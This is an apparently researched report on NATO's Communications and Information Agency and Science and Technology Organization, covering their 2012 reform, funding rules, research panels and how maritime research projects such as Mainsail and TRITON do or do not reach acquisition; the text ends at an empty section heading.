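# The NATO Communications and Information Agency and the NATO Science and Technology Organization: how defence research reaches acquisition

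## What NCIA and the STO are, and how the 2012 reform divided their work

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys, builds and runs the systems through which NATO's headquarters and military commands communicate, share information and direct forces. The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) is the alliance's research body. It consists of a governing board, standing panels in which national experts do the research, and three executive bodies, one of them a maritime laboratory at La Spezia in Italy. Both organizations date from 1 July 2012, when a reform of NATO's agencies took effect. The reform left research and acquisition in separate organizations, each with its own board and funding.

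### The reform and the bodies it replaced

At the 2010 Lisbon summit, NATO's heads of state and government agreed to reform the alliance's 14 agencies, which were then spread over seven member states. They chose three themes for the new structure: procurement, support, and communications and information (NATO, 2022). Research was not one of the three, but it still got its own body. Four organizations emerged in July 2012: NCIA, an agency for support and procurement, an agency for standardization, and the STO (NATO, 2024).

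NCIA absorbed the NATO Consultation, Command and Control Agency (NC3A), most of the agency that provided communication and information services, the management agency for the air command and control system, the programme office for theatre ballistic missile defence, and information technology staff from NATO headquarters. The STO combined two older research bodies: the Research and Technology Organisation, which ran the panels, and the NATO Undersea Research Centre, which became the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE). The Research and Technology Organisation had been formed in 1998 from a defence research group and an aerospace advisory group that dated from 1952.

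The two sides already had formal contact before the reform. The NATO Research and Technology Organisation's *RTO New Member Welcome Booklet* (2011) has a chart of the NATO bodies that the research organization dealt with. NC3A and every other body on the chart except the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body, sent representatives to a coordination group led by the chairman of the research board. Most of the bodies also had non-voting ex-officio places in the research organization's own structure, and its leaders attended their meetings in return. NC3A was probably among them, though the booklet doesn't list them by name.

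### NCIA's charter

Legally, NCIA is the executive arm of the NATO Communications and Information Organisation (NCIO), to which every member state belongs. NCIO's other permanent part is the Agency Supervisory Board, on which each country has one representative with decision-making authority. The board decides by consensus, approves NCIA's business plan and programme of work, and reports to the Council.

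Deputy Secretary General Alexander Vershbow circulated NCIA's charter to the Council on 14 June 2012 and said he would assume approval unless he received objections by noon on 19 June. Article 31 of the charter (NATO, 2012) made the agency the alliance's "principal C3 capability deliverer and CIS service provider", over the whole life of a capability. C3 means consultation, command and control; CIS means communication and information systems. Under that article, NCIA's mission is to deliver C3 capabilities to those with a requirement for them, to provide secure CIS services to its customers, and to do other work, such as countering improvised explosive devices, where the supervisory board approves.

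Article 31 gives NCIA ten tasks, most of them in engineering and operations: system design, integration, testing, maintenance, cyber defence and the management of assigned programmes. Research as such is not among them. The closest task, in article 31(c)(9), is to conduct studies for NATO bodies and other customers, and to advise and assist them, in science, technology and operational analysis. This remit is fairly broad, but NCIA carries out the studies at a customer's request. Article 31 neither requires NCIA to take up the results of STO research nor bars it from doing so.

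The last of those domains, operational analysis, uses quantitative methods to support military decisions. It overlaps with the work of the STO, whose System Analysis and Studies panel carries out such analysis and develops methods for it. A 2012 study of NATO's operational research capability covered the same field and might have shown how the alliance intended to divide the work, but a search found no public record of what the study meant for NCIA.

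Article 31(c)(5) also gives NCIA a role in large purchases, as "host nation" for projects under the NATO Security Investment Programme, one of the shared budgets to which all members contribute. The host nation is whoever takes responsibility for delivering the project, and need not be a country. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements of the NCIO* (2025) describes cases in which the Investment Committee appoints NCIO to deliver a system that another NATO body then operates, with no further involvement from NCIO during the system's life.

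Under the charter's definitions, the member states provide common funding in agreed shares, the strategic commands identify the requirements and priorities, and the Council agrees the level of funding. The two strategic commands are Allied Command Operations, which runs operations, and Allied Command Transformation, which develops future capabilities. NCIA then carries out the work. It follows, though no document says so, that a researcher who has convinced NCIA's engineers of a new technique still has to convince the strategic commands, because the result must become part of a requirement before a common-funded purchase.

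The 2012 charter may have been amended since. Only the Council can amend it, and each new common-funded or multinational programme with its own governing committee was expected to add an annex. A search found no amended text. NATO's 2022 description of the agency and the audit of its 2024 accounts both show the same structure and much the same mission, so the articles on purpose and governance have probably survived, but outsiders cannot rule out changes of detail.

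### Customer funding

Under Articles 50 to 52, NCIO normally has no general budget, and this shapes NCIA's relations with research more than any other rule. Customers fund NCIO by paying for work they have ordered. A customer is a country, a NATO body or another approved entity that holds a budget and can sign an agreement for a defined product at an agreed cost and date. The member states may pay separately for the supervisory board's secretariat and meetings, which keeps the board independent of the agency it supervises.

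Customers pay the direct cost of the work plus an overhead. They must agree to a charge before NCIA incurs it, and NCIA may not sign a contract that would require more money than the customer has accepted. The supervisory board endorses the rates each year, and NATO's Budget Committee approves them on behalf of all customers. The agency should break even over the planning period.

The 2024 accounts fit that description closely. NCIO earned €906 million and had expenses of €1,069 million, of which €163 million was a write-down of assets and inventory. Without the write-down, income and expenses match to the nearest million.

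The 2012 reform extended an existing model of customer funding. The International Board of Auditors for NATO (2009) completed a performance audit of customer funding at NC3A in 2008, so at least one of NCIA's predecessors already worked this way.

Some of the money that customers pay NCIA is common funding. For instance, a strategic command may pay from the NATO Military Budget, and money for an investment project may come from the Security Investment Programme. Such money is called common funding because of its source and customer funding because of how NCIA receives it.

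### How the STO works

According to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements of the STO* (2025), the STO exists to conduct and promote research, give advice, and contribute to NATO's ability to "influence" the development of capabilities. NCIA is responsible for delivering those capabilities, at least for command and information systems.

The Science and Technology Board governs the STO. Its chairman, the NATO Chief Scientist, is also the senior scientific adviser to NATO's leaders and heads the Office of the Chief Scientist in Brussels, one of the STO's three executive bodies. The other two are the Collaboration Support Office near Paris, which gives the panels administrative help, and CMRE. The STO had seven panels (one of them called a Group) throughout its first decade. The STO's *2024 NATO STO Highlights* lists an eighth, on technology and science incubation, which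 was created in 2024 to begin work in 2025.

Nearly all the research happens in one of two ways. In the first, countries lend their own experts to panels. *STO at a Glance*, the STO's tenth-anniversary brochure, puts this network at more than 5,000 experts, who are paid by their national employers and work on national priorities. Teams form around a shared problem, usually for up to three years, and their studies and meetings together make up the collaborative programme of work (CPoW). The STO's *CPoW 2024* counts 343 activities as of 1 January 2024. NATO's common funds pay for the office that supports the panels, but for hardly any of the science.

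CMRE is a laboratory with its own scientists, engineers and two research vessels. Since January 2013 it has been funded by its customers, as NCIA is, and it plans its programme with them. Allied Command Transformation is the biggest customer, and the others include defence ministries, companies, universities and the European Union. Each year CMRE submits a financial plan and its charge-out rates to a finance subgroup of the Science and Technology Board.

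(The Chief Scientist's office also commissions some work from its own budget, mainly advice and assessments of technology trends.)

The STO handles much less money than NCIA. Its expenses for 2024 were €45.2 million, and CMRE alone had revenue of more than €36 million, about three quarters of the STO's total income. But a comparison with NCIO's €906 million exaggerates the difference in size, because it leaves out the salaries of the experts on the STO's panels. National ministries, laboratories and universities pay these salaries, which must be the largest cost of STO research, and no total has been published.

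### Who sits on whose board

The members of the Science and Technology Board are typically the officials in charge of their countries' defence research budgets, and only they have decision-making authority. The anniversary brochure also mentions representatives of other NATO bodies in the wider science and technology community, but does not name those bodies. The STO's report for 2012 listed NCIA as a stakeholder and stated that all stakeholders were represented on the Board. Taken together, these statements mean that NCIA has a seat on the Board but no vote.

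The STO's own charter should confirm this, but a search did not find its text. The audited accounts give its reference number, C-M(2012)0046, and describe a provision that makes the Science and Technology Board responsible for "unified governance over NATO S&T" and for a long-term strategy. A broad reading of that provision would cover the scientific studies NCIA performs under article 31(c)(9), but it is unknown whether the Board has ever directed or reviewed them. NCIO must follow Council-approved policies from NATO's Senior Policy Committees. The C3 Board is one of these committees, but no document found so far identifies the Science and Technology Board as one.

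The arrangement is not reciprocal. Article 25(e) of the NCIO charter reserves permanent non-voting seats on the supervisory board for NCIA's main customers (the two strategic commands, NATO headquarters, and the agencies for support and procurement), but not for the STO. The board may invite other NATO bodies to its meetings, permanently or for a single item, so the STO could attend, but there is no public sign that it has a standing invitation. In 2011, by contrast, the research organization said that it and other NATO bodies attended each other's meetings.

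Two later documents suggest the same. In the introduction to the 2024 accounts, the Chief Scientist listed the stakeholders with which his office had coordinated more closely that year. The list includes the Military Committee, Allied Command Transformation and several divisions of NATO headquarters, but not NCIA. NATO's 2022 page on NCIA lists industry, academia and not-for-profit organizations as the agency's partners in innovation and does not mention the STO. Both documents are short summaries, so these omissions are weak evidence.

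The one clearly documented dealing between the STO and NCIA concerns shared services at NATO headquarters, not research. The duties of a post in the Chief Scientist's office, advertised on the recruitment site Impactpool, include liaising with NCIA as the provider of these services and following up the related service agreements. In this respect the STO is a customer of NCIA, as most NATO offices are.

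The same governments are represented on both boards. A country's research director sits on one, and its representative for communications agencies sits on the other. If the two talk at home, research can influence acquisition without this being recorded in any NATO document. How often they do so can only be guessed.

### What the money means for research

If a data fusion expert at a national laboratory wants to join an STO research task group for three years, her employer pays her salary and travel, and her country's panel member can arrange the rest. If she works for NCIA, her hours must be charged to a customer, such as Allied Command Transformation, which has to agree beforehand that her time on the group is part of the work it is paying for.

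This is a tentative inference from articles 50 to 52, since the charter has no clause on research time. The definition of overheads covers staff functions that cannot be assigned to a single project, such as those of the general manager and the legal adviser. The list is open, so a modest amount of scientific liaison might fit. The supervisory board may also call for advance funds from the member states, but only for capital investment and on condition that customers pay the money back later. The rules do not provide a standing research budget that NCIA could use to follow up a promising STO result on its own initiative.

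Countries that want NCIA to develop a research result further have another way to pay. Under articles 46 to 48, two or more of them can form a partnership with NCIO and buy technical expertise or support from the agency, for example to develop an interoperability standard or a common software baseline. The supervisory board must approve each partnership. Nations that had finished a panel study together could use this route without common funding or a requirement from a strategic command.

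CMRE's difficulty is that development and acquisition are paid for separately. A customer pays the laboratory to develop a prototype and test it at sea, but that payment doesn't cover any work by NCIA. If NATO then wants the system in service, someone has to find a second budget for acquisition and support, and if that budget is common-funded, a strategic command also has to state the requirement. Allied Command Transformation is the obvious candidate to connect development to acquisition, because it is CMRE's largest customer and one of NCIA's main customers, and has a permanent seat on the agency's supervisory board.

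## The research panels: how studies are made and where NCIA takes part

A full panel study takes about four years, with one year to find out whether the idea is worth pursuing and up to three for the research. NCIA can take part, but public documents show its staff in only one named study, on directed energy weapons. The STO's summaries of its main AI studies do not mention the agency.

### From an idea to a report

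Each study has a code made up of its panel's initials and a number. IST stands for the Information Systems Technology panel, SAS for System Analysis and Studies, SCI for Systems Concepts and Integration, and MSG for the NATO Modelling and Simulation Group. A study with two sets of initials belongs to two panels.

NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* sets out the rules for starting a study. Countries, panel members, scientists in the network and NATO bodies can suggest one. At least four countries must support the idea before work begins. Its backers write a proposal, which the panel must endorse unanimously around one of its two yearly business meetings.

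To find out whether an idea is feasible, the panel can first set up an exploratory team on its own authority. Such teams usually work for a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the STO's AI research since 2010. A more mature idea can skip this stage.

A research task group, the usual form for a full study, also needs the consent of the Science and Technology Board. Board members have two weeks to object, and if nobody does, the group can start. It has three years, though delays can extend this. Its work may include field trials or a joint demonstration of technology.

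NCIA can therefore suggest a study of a problem its engineers have run into, but it cannot start one alone. Four governments have to want the study, and any one country on the panel can stop it.

Members of a group come from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. They join through their country's national coordinator or by contacting the panel's office. Their employers pay for their time, which for NCIA staff means finding a customer willing to cover it.

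The group normally finishes by writing a technical report, and the report's classification determines who can read it. According to Granak and colleagues, anyone can download the open-access reports, but most of the AI research is "NATO Unclassified", which despite the name does not mean public. Readers of these reports need an account on the STO's website, which is available to people from allied and partner countries and to in-house staff. For the few reports marked NATO Restricted or higher, the STO lists the title but releases the text only to people who need it for their work.

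Lack of access is therefore unlikely to be the reason panel research doesn't reach NCIA's systems. Companies that sell to NCIA may find the research harder to get. The distribution notice on the AI survey limits it to NATO, allied government agencies and their contractors, plus anyone a national coordinator approves, so a start-up without a defence contract would need a coordinator's approval to read research relevant to its product.

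The groups' data are harder to get than their reports. NATO Association of Canada's *Cyber Security and Emerging Threats* quotes an STO report that describes data sharing in the programme as "largely limited to individual Research Task Groups". The STO has a Data and Sharing Hub to address this. If NCIA wanted to test an AI product on a panel's data, it would probably have to ask the group directly, and the group may have disbanded by then.

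The number of studies has grown considerably since 2012, when the programme probably had about 150 activities, although a search found no count from that year. The NATO Science & Technology Organization (STO) reported more than 400 for 2024. The totals depend on the date and on what the STO includes. On 1 January 2024 there were 343 activities, made up of 275 full activities (199 of them research task groups), 63 exploratory teams and five support projects. Some had finished their research and were awaiting publication. The total usually rises during the year as the panels add studies after their meetings. Even the 275 full activities are well above the 2012 estimate.

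As this research grows, NCIA has more of it to follow but no general budget for doing so. The IST panel, whose field is closest to the agency's, led 41 activities at the start of 2024.

### NCIA's one confirmed study

SAS-SCI-209 is a research team studying how to integrate directed energy weapons into NATO's forces. It held its first in-person meeting in April 2025, at the Collaboration Support Office. Experts from seven NATO countries and NCIA attended, according to NATO STO's *NATO Science and Technology (STO) Key Publications*. The work covers high-energy lasers and high-power radio-frequency systems, which can disturb or damage electronics. Over three years, the team plans to assess how ready the weapons are, how difficult they would be to integrate and what strategic benefits they offer. It aims to inform investment decisions and envisages NATO fielding such weapons by 2032.

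The STO's announcement does not name the NCIA staff or describe their role. Two parts of the agency's remit may explain its interest in directed energy, a surprising subject for an agency that works on communications and command systems. A laser used against drones or missiles would need to exchange data with systems from the air command and missile defence programmes that NCIA took over in 2012, and both the agency and the SAS panel do operational analysis.

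A search of public material from the IST, modelling and systems analysis panels found no other study with a named NCIA author or member. Several of the studies without one would have suited the agency, judging by their titles. IST-180, for instance, dealt with network management and cyber defence for Federated Mission Networking, the effort to make allied networks work together on operations. MSG-201 dealt with simulation for Federated Mission Networking.

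This doesn't show that NCIA took no part. The STO's yearly summaries rarely name a team's members, and most of the reports that would name them require an account. The panels and some of the teams also include representatives of NATO bodies. SCI-357, a comparison of allied space strategies, was to have members from several NATO bodies, which the STO did not name. NCIA has very probably contributed to other studies, but outsiders cannot tell which ones or how much it contributed.

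### ANTICIPE: an AI decision aid in a NATO exercise

Of the panels' AI projects, IST-192 came closest to the command systems that NCIA supplies. It tested ANTICIPE, a prototype that helps a headquarters keep track of the "commander's critical information requirements" by automatically extracting and processing the relevant information. These requirements are the things a commander needs to know to make a particular decision. For example, a commander might need to know whether an enemy brigade has begun to cross a river.

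In *AI in support of complex decision-making* (2019), Desclaux, a retired lieutenant general, presented ANTICIPE as a joint project of academia and industry. The slides link each requirement to "triggers" and "cues". Presumably a trigger is an event that calls for a decision, and a cue is a sign that the event is coming.

The prototype took a long time to reach an exercise, and the date apparently slipped twice. An earlier task group, IST-157, was already at work in 2017, when NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) began to send it two experts. The centre's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020) describes a plan to test ANTICIPE at the Steadfast Jupiter-Jaguar exercise in 2020. The STO's programme for 2024 still lists IST-192 under the title "ANTICIPE@STJU-22", which suggests a later plan for the 2022 exercise. The test took place at Steadfast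 Jupiter 2023, and the STO changed the number in the title to 23 in its highlights for that year.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2023 Fact Sheet EiE STJU23* (2023) lists ANTICIPE as one of seven experiments planned for the exercise, which was scheduled for 10 to 19 October. The scenario was a high-intensity war against an adversary of roughly equal strength. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023), the researchers wanted to see how the tool affected decisions in complex situations and how it changed the way staff drew up, monitored and assessed the commander's information requirements. They also studied the operators' trust in the system, situational awareness, mental workload and how well they worked with the machine.

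The NATO Science & Technology Organization calls ANTICIPE the first AI-based decision aid tested in an Article 5 exercise, which rehearses the collective defence of an ally. It says the prototype showed how AI can speed up decisions by improving the handling of critical information. But its summary includes no decision times, error rates or comparison with staff who worked without the tool. The summary is therefore weak evidence that the prototype helped commanders decide faster or better, though it is good evidence that a headquarters could try it under realistic conditions.

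The Innovation Branch of Allied Command Transformation sponsored the experiment. This put IST-192 in a better position than most panel studies, because the command could also state a requirement. Even so, neither the STO's summary nor the command's fact sheet on the experiment mentions NCIA or a plan to acquire the tool. If ANTICIPE had gone further, someone would also have had to settle what NATO could buy and from whom, because the prototype came from a group of universities and companies.

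### Shared sensors and networks at the edge

SAS-158 used AI to plan the use of sensors belonging to different countries. The group set out to design a planning system for missions in which many sensors share a network. It worked with simulated scenarios that varied the types of sensor, the platforms carrying them and the connections between them. Its models proposed an allocation of sensors and then checked whether it would achieve the mission's objectives. The group also provided material for a future standard on federated sensor planning. Because the work was all simulated, it did not show how well the method would cope with real equipment, or with countries reluctant to share theirs.

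IST-176 studied how commercial devices on the "internet of things", such as cameras and environmental sensors, could send useful data to military command systems. The group reviewed civilian standards and existing STANAGs, NATO's standardization agreements, then ran experiments in which federated systems exchanged messages through MQTT, a widely used protocol. In MQTT, a device publishes a message on a topic, and a server passes it to every system subscribed to that topic. This suits devices with little power or bandwidth. The STO describes the experiments as successful, and the group recommended more work on AI that runs close to the devices. A follow-on study, IST-223, is to continue the group's work.

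IST-193 worked on a related problem. Troops in the field collect more and more data, but their radio links are slow, congested or broken. The group designed ways to process data near where it is collected, known as edge computing, and to move computing tasks automatically as connections change. By the time of the 2024 highlights, it had published technical papers but not its final report, which was to include recommendations for "tactical clouds" that allies can share. Participants in IST-208, a symposium on the same subject, discussed managing such services with Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes programs across many computers. They also warned that the added complexity would require new approaches to cybersecurity.

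The STO's summaries of SAS-158, IST-176 and IST-193 don't mention NCIA either. But the agency could use results from this kind of research without buying anything from the researchers. An NCIA engineer who had read the IST-176 report might specify MQTT for a new system, and nobody would have a reason to record where the idea came from. The lack of a recorded link is therefore weaker evidence that the research went unused than it is with ANTICIPE, which was a distinct product that NATO would have had to acquire and support.

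### AI security

Machine learning systems have weaknesses that ordinary cybersecurity does not cover. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no change, but the system misidentifies what it shows. Attackers can also tamper with the data a system learns from. In 2022 Granak and colleagues described robustness as an open research problem and called for changes in how developers train, test and validate these systems so that they can withstand manipulated inputs.

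The IST panel already had an exploratory team on threats to a coalition's AI systems, and in 2024 it added several larger activities to its programme. IST-221 is a research task group on defence against adversarial attacks on machine learning. IST-215 covers AI assurance and security, where assurance means evidence that a system will behave as intended. The panel also planned IST-210, a symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems. Another new group, IST-207, covers military applications of large language models.

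NCIA could use this research directly, because it has to test the systems it delivers and defend them against attack. But a search found only the titles of IST-221 and IST-210, with no findings from the task group, no proceedings from the symposium and no record of NCIA's involvement in either. On the normal schedule IST-221 runs until 2027, so its final report will come too late for the AI that NCIA bought in 2025 and 2026. The agency could have learned something earlier if its staff knew members of the group, or if the symposium took place in time and they attended.

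### The valley of death

The STO's strategies treat moving research into use as a problem. One aim of the NATO science and technology strategy is to encourage demonstrations that narrow the gap between research and the delivery of capabilities. In defence research, this gap is usually called the "valley of death": a technology works in a trial, but nobody takes on the cost and effort of turning it into something armed forces can use. The 2024–2030 strategy for the panels' programme also calls for timely use of the results.

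The SAS-140 group, which studied directed energy weapons, addressed the problem most directly. It concluded that the gap appears earlier and is more serious for disruptive technologies than for others. The group proposed a framework for bringing a new capability into service, with a scale of "capability readiness levels".

Engineers already use technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). A laser could score well on that scale even if the armed forces had no doctrine or trained crews for it and had not included it in their plans. A scale for the whole capability should reveal these gaps sooner, although the STO's public summary does not define the scale's levels.

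The NATO Science & Technology Organization presents this work as a solution to the valley of death, but that claim seems too strong. A readiness scale could help a strategic command decide when to write a requirement and help NCIA judge what remains to be done, but it provides no money and doesn't require anyone to act.

SAS-SCI-209 continues this line of research and will build on earlier STO work, including a Military Utility Readiness Framework. Its members have a target date for getting weapons into service. The study is therefore unusually close to acquisition, though not to NCIA's main business. It is the only study in which the agency's participation is certain.

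MSG-179, a study by the Modelling and Simulation Group, examined when a simulation is worth using in buying a system. Its framework classifies each case by the acquisition activity, the object the buyer is working on, the reason for using a simulation and the method. The group also produced labels for tagging existing models and tried the framework on sample cases. An NCIA project manager could use the framework to find a simulation for testing a design before signing a contract, but the summary doesn't report that anyone at the agency has done so.

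MSG-195 has the best claim to have moved from research into acquisition. It was the third phase of work on "modelling and simulation as a service", in which users run simulations on demand in the cloud instead of installing and maintaining them locally. The group developed the relevant standards further and demonstrated the system in realistic settings. The STO reports that "various international acquisition programs" have adopted the results, but it does not name the programs, so the claim is hard to check and NCIA may or may not be among the buyers.

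MSG-195 probably benefited from building on two earlier phases, since a single task group has only about three years. It probably also helped that the Modelling and Simulation Group has authority over NATO's simulation standards, delegated by the Conference of National Armaments Directors, the senior NATO committee for cooperation on equipment. Most panels have to persuade another body to turn their findings into a standard, but this can succeed. IST-174, on underwater communications, defined protocols that are now part of STANAGs. Once a standard exists, NCIA or a national ministry can require it in a contract, and the research reaches the product even if the buyer has never dealt with the group that did it.

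## The maritime research centre at La Spezia: from sea trials to NATO systems

Members of a research task group return to their national employers when it finishes, but CMRE keeps its researchers. CMRE's *Financial Overview* puts its staff at 155 at the end of 2025, with an average of ten years' service. The centre can build a prototype, test it from one of its own two ships, fix what went wrong and try again the following year, whereas a panel would have to find a country willing to lend a ship.

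This makes CMRE the part of the STO most likely to produce something NATO could put into service, but CMRE doesn't work for NCIA, the agency that would buy it. Allied Command Transformation provides more than 80% of CMRE's revenue and sets out what it wants in a yearly programme of work, according to CMRE's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Smaller customers in 2025 included Allied Maritime Command (MARCOM), which commands NATO's naval forces, and SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations. NCIA funded none of the 2025 projects described below.

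Allied Command Transformation therefore stands between CMRE and NCIA. CMRE delivers its results to the command, not to NCIA. Customer funding also makes direct cooperation awkward, because an NCIA customer would presumably have to pay for any help from a CMRE scientist, including overheads, which CMRE recovers at a rate of 71.2%.

### Listening for submarines

CMRE's anti-submarine research relies on networks of underwater vehicles, gliders and seabed sensors that listen for submarines, share their detections and adapt to conditions in the water.

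In October 2023 the centre tested a larger network than before off Elba, with new decision software. Its vehicles had previously used finite-state machines, in which programmers list every mode a vehicle can be in, such as searching or tracking, and every event that switches it between modes. A new mode may need links to many of the old ones. The new software used behaviour trees, which arrange tasks as branches. The vehicle repeatedly works through the tree to find the task that fits its situation, and programmers can add a branch without rewriting the rest. Being able to add tasks this way matters more as more vehicles work together.

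In an earlier trial that year, COLD23, the team placed acoustic sensors and quantum magnetometers on the seabed near Bear Island, in the Barents Sea. They wanted to know how similar the signals at widely spaced sensors remain as the target moves away, because software can combine the signals to pick out a faint target only while they are similar enough.

An Italian submarine took part in COLD 25, presumably as the target, according to CMRE's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies for Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare*. In June 2025 the centre adapted a network of uncrewed systems at short notice for Task Force X, an Allied Command Transformation initiative that supported NATO's stepped-up surveillance of the Baltic. The equipment was therefore ready enough for use outside the test range. CMRE's summary gives no detection ranges or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot judge how well the network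 finds submarines. The absence of these figures is not a sign of failure, because navies tend to keep them secret.

### Finding mines

The search for a mine on the seabed usually starts with a sonar image. Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes from successive points along a vehicle's path to show the finer detail that a much longer sonar would record. CMRE tested a low-frequency, high-resolution version from its smaller ship, the Leonardo, in 2023.

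Software then has to tell mines from rocks and debris. The usual method is deep learning, in which developers train a neural network on many sonar images where experts have marked the mines, until its output matches the experts' labels. The network may fail when the seabed or the sonar differs from those in its training images.

This is probably why CMRE held the 2025 SEPIEX25 trial, which collected data for automatic mine recognition with new sonars. CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare* reports that 23 outside participants from seven NATO countries took part. The summary gives no accuracy figures, which are more likely to appear in the centre's research papers. CMRE is also developing a standard format for sonar data, which should make it easier for countries to pool their images.

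The centre uses an aerial drone with onboard recognition software to find mines drifting on the surface. It flew the drone at two exercises off Portugal in September 2025 and again in Istanbul that October, where the drone detected and tracked drifting mines and reported their positions autonomously. CMRE calls the demonstrations successful but doesn't say how many mines the drone missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

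### Standards for uncrewed vehicles

STANAG 4817 is meant to let uncrewed vehicles from different countries work with each other and with NATO's command systems. In Navy Leaders' *REPMUS 2025 and Dynamic Messenger Taking Giant Strides Towards NATO Interoperability* (2025), Joao Alves, a programme manager at CMRE, says that besides the exchange of positions, the standard covers the ability to give a vehicle a new task mid-mission and rules for cataloguing its data.

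CMRE is the lead author of the volume on maritime systems, according to its *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers*. It has also implemented the draft in C3MRE, its software for connecting and controlling vehicles, so that it can find faults in the draft by using it.

The tests grew in 2025. At CWIX, Allied Command Transformation's annual interoperability exercise, the centre used simulated data and live feeds from dozens of vehicles and other assets in the Baltic. In September it tested the resulting version of C3MRE at sea off Portugal, during the REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger exercises. CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations* reports that more than 200 vehicles and sensors connected to C3MRE, which processed several thousand messages a minute and gave MARCOM's staff a shared picture of the exercise.

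In October CMRE took the standard to Istanbul Technical University for SHINE, the event that closes Allied Command Transformation's yearly innovation cycle. There it supported an intelligence and surveillance experiment in which participants controlled different types of maritime vehicle and used their data. Together these events are good evidence that the protocols work with many vehicles at once. They are weaker evidence of reliability, since CMRE does not report delays or lost messages.

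Dynamic Messenger also produced the clearest operational link to NCIA. During the exercise, CMRE used research software to send the vehicles' positions and the contacts they had detected to the Coalition Shared Data database, where any staff with access could see them. The database is an NCIA-led initiative for sharing intelligence among allies and partners. CMRE doesn't say whether the connection lasted beyond the exercise.

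NCIA could provide a more permanent route by requiring the finished standard in its contracts. But the standard was still a draft in 2025, and none of the accounts of these trials mentions an NCIA purchase that requires it.

Underwater communication is further along, because NATO standards already include the protocols from panel study IST-174. Radio fades quickly in seawater, so vehicles mostly signal by sound. An enemy can hear these signals too, and sound carries little data, so any security measure has to fit into very short messages.

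CMRE's own work in this field centres on JANUS (STANAG 4748), the NATO standard for digital underwater signalling. NATO released a new version in 2024, and a support team led by CMRE started work in 2025. The new version may contain some of IST-174's results, but CMRE does not mention the study in its account. Either way, these standards mainly concern the makers of underwater vehicles and modems, whereas NCIA buys command systems, which would normally receive the data only after it had left the water.

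### Mainsail

Mainsail, CMRE's software for protecting undersea cables and pipelines, went quickly from prototype to daily use. The centre developed it with Allied Command Transformation and MARCOM and showed it at SHINE in October 2024, after a few months of development, according to a MARCOM officer. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Mainsail* (2025) lists satellite imagery, sonar and underwater sensors among Mainsail's data sources.

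The software combines these data and uses machine learning to analyse "patterns of life", or how ships normally behave in an area. It alerts the operator when a ship near a cable or pipeline behaves differently. Cameron (2025) explains in a video about the tool that one warning sign is a vessel that seems to leave its course. A captain may also slow down or turn because of bad weather or engine trouble, so unusual behaviour is not necessarily hostile. The public descriptions do not include the type of model or the share of alerts that prove false.

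CMRE added new kinds of data to Mainsail in 2025. During Task Force X, information from uncrewed vessels in the Baltic passed into Mainsail through the CWIX command-and-control framework, according to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025). In a separate sea trial, an AI algorithm estimated the distance to several ships at once from the noise picked up by a single hydrophone, an underwater microphone. Because one hydrophone can't triangulate a ship's position, the algorithm has to infer distance from the sound itself. It ran on the sensor platform and sent its estimates to Mainsail's operators in real time. CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations* calls the tests successful but does not give the size of the errors.

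Allied Command Operations and MARCOM have run Mainsail day and night since December 2024, two months after it was first shown at SHINE. CMRE, which developed the software, still maintains it. In 2025 the centre fixed bugs, added playback of ships' tracks and improved the handling of alerts. MARCOM also paid it to harden the software and prepare it for production, which a laboratory would normally want another organisation to do.

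In February 2026, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* reported that ownership of Mainsail was passing from that command to Allied Command Operations and MARCOM, to support wider use and long-term upkeep. The article does not mention NCIA. There is no public record of a handover to the agency, and its *Annual Report 2025* doesn't mention the software.

NATO has also not said publicly who hosts Mainsail. The system uses cloud technology and could run in CMRE's own data centre for cloud services, on an NCIA platform or on a public cloud. CMRE already runs other software on the last two. NCIA has a support unit at Northwood, so it probably supports at least some of the computers and networks that MARCOM's staff use to reach Mainsail, but this would not make it responsible for the application. A fuller account may exist, since CMRE (2026) also distributed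 a printed annual report at a higher classification than the public one.

CMRE describes Mainsail as a successful transfer of technology to its users, which is fair as far as use is concerned. The project closed much of the gap between research and operational use because MARCOM was involved from the start and the commands could pay CMRE directly, without waiting for a common-funded purchase. But a research centre of 155 people now supports a system that NATO relies on around the clock. If the new owners want another organization to take over that support, NCIA is the obvious candidate under its charter, though nobody has announced such a plan.

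### TRITON

NCIA's own maritime programme, TRITON, is a common-funded project to give NATO's commands a single system for maritime operations, including a shared picture of naval and merchant shipping. According to NCIA's *The Messenger of the Sea* (2017), CMRE would provide basic research and help with prototypes, which the project would then "formally" apply. This is the strongest public evidence of a planned route from CMRE's research into an NCIA purchase.

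It is evidence only of a plan. NCIA awarded the contract to the Canadian company MDA Systems that December. Its announcement did not mention CMRE, and a search found no later document showing that TRITON used the centre's work. MDA may have received research or advice from CMRE that neither publicized.

The second phase of TRITON would suit CMRE even better, because it covers the planning and assessment of mine warfare. The centre develops algorithms for planning such operations, and its prototype "data fusion cell" managed all the mine warfare data at the 2025 exercises off Portugal. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *TRITON Phase 2 RFI Q&A Session* (2021) estimated the capital cost at €14.2 million, with a contract planned for the second quarter of 2025 and initial use for early 2028. A search found no newer schedule and no sign that NCIA had awarded the contract, and the agency's report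 for 2025 does not mention TRITON.

TRITON is also a precedent for what could happen to Mainsail. NCIA's *NCI Agency awards contract for project TRITON* (2017) lists a "demonstrator prototype" for maritime situational awareness among the systems that TRITON was to replace. NATO had evidently used a prototype and then held an international competition for its successor. No public document proposes doing the same with Mainsail, but if NATO did, the winning company might write entirely new code, and CMRE's contribution would remain mainly in the requirements.

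### CMRE software on an NCIA platform

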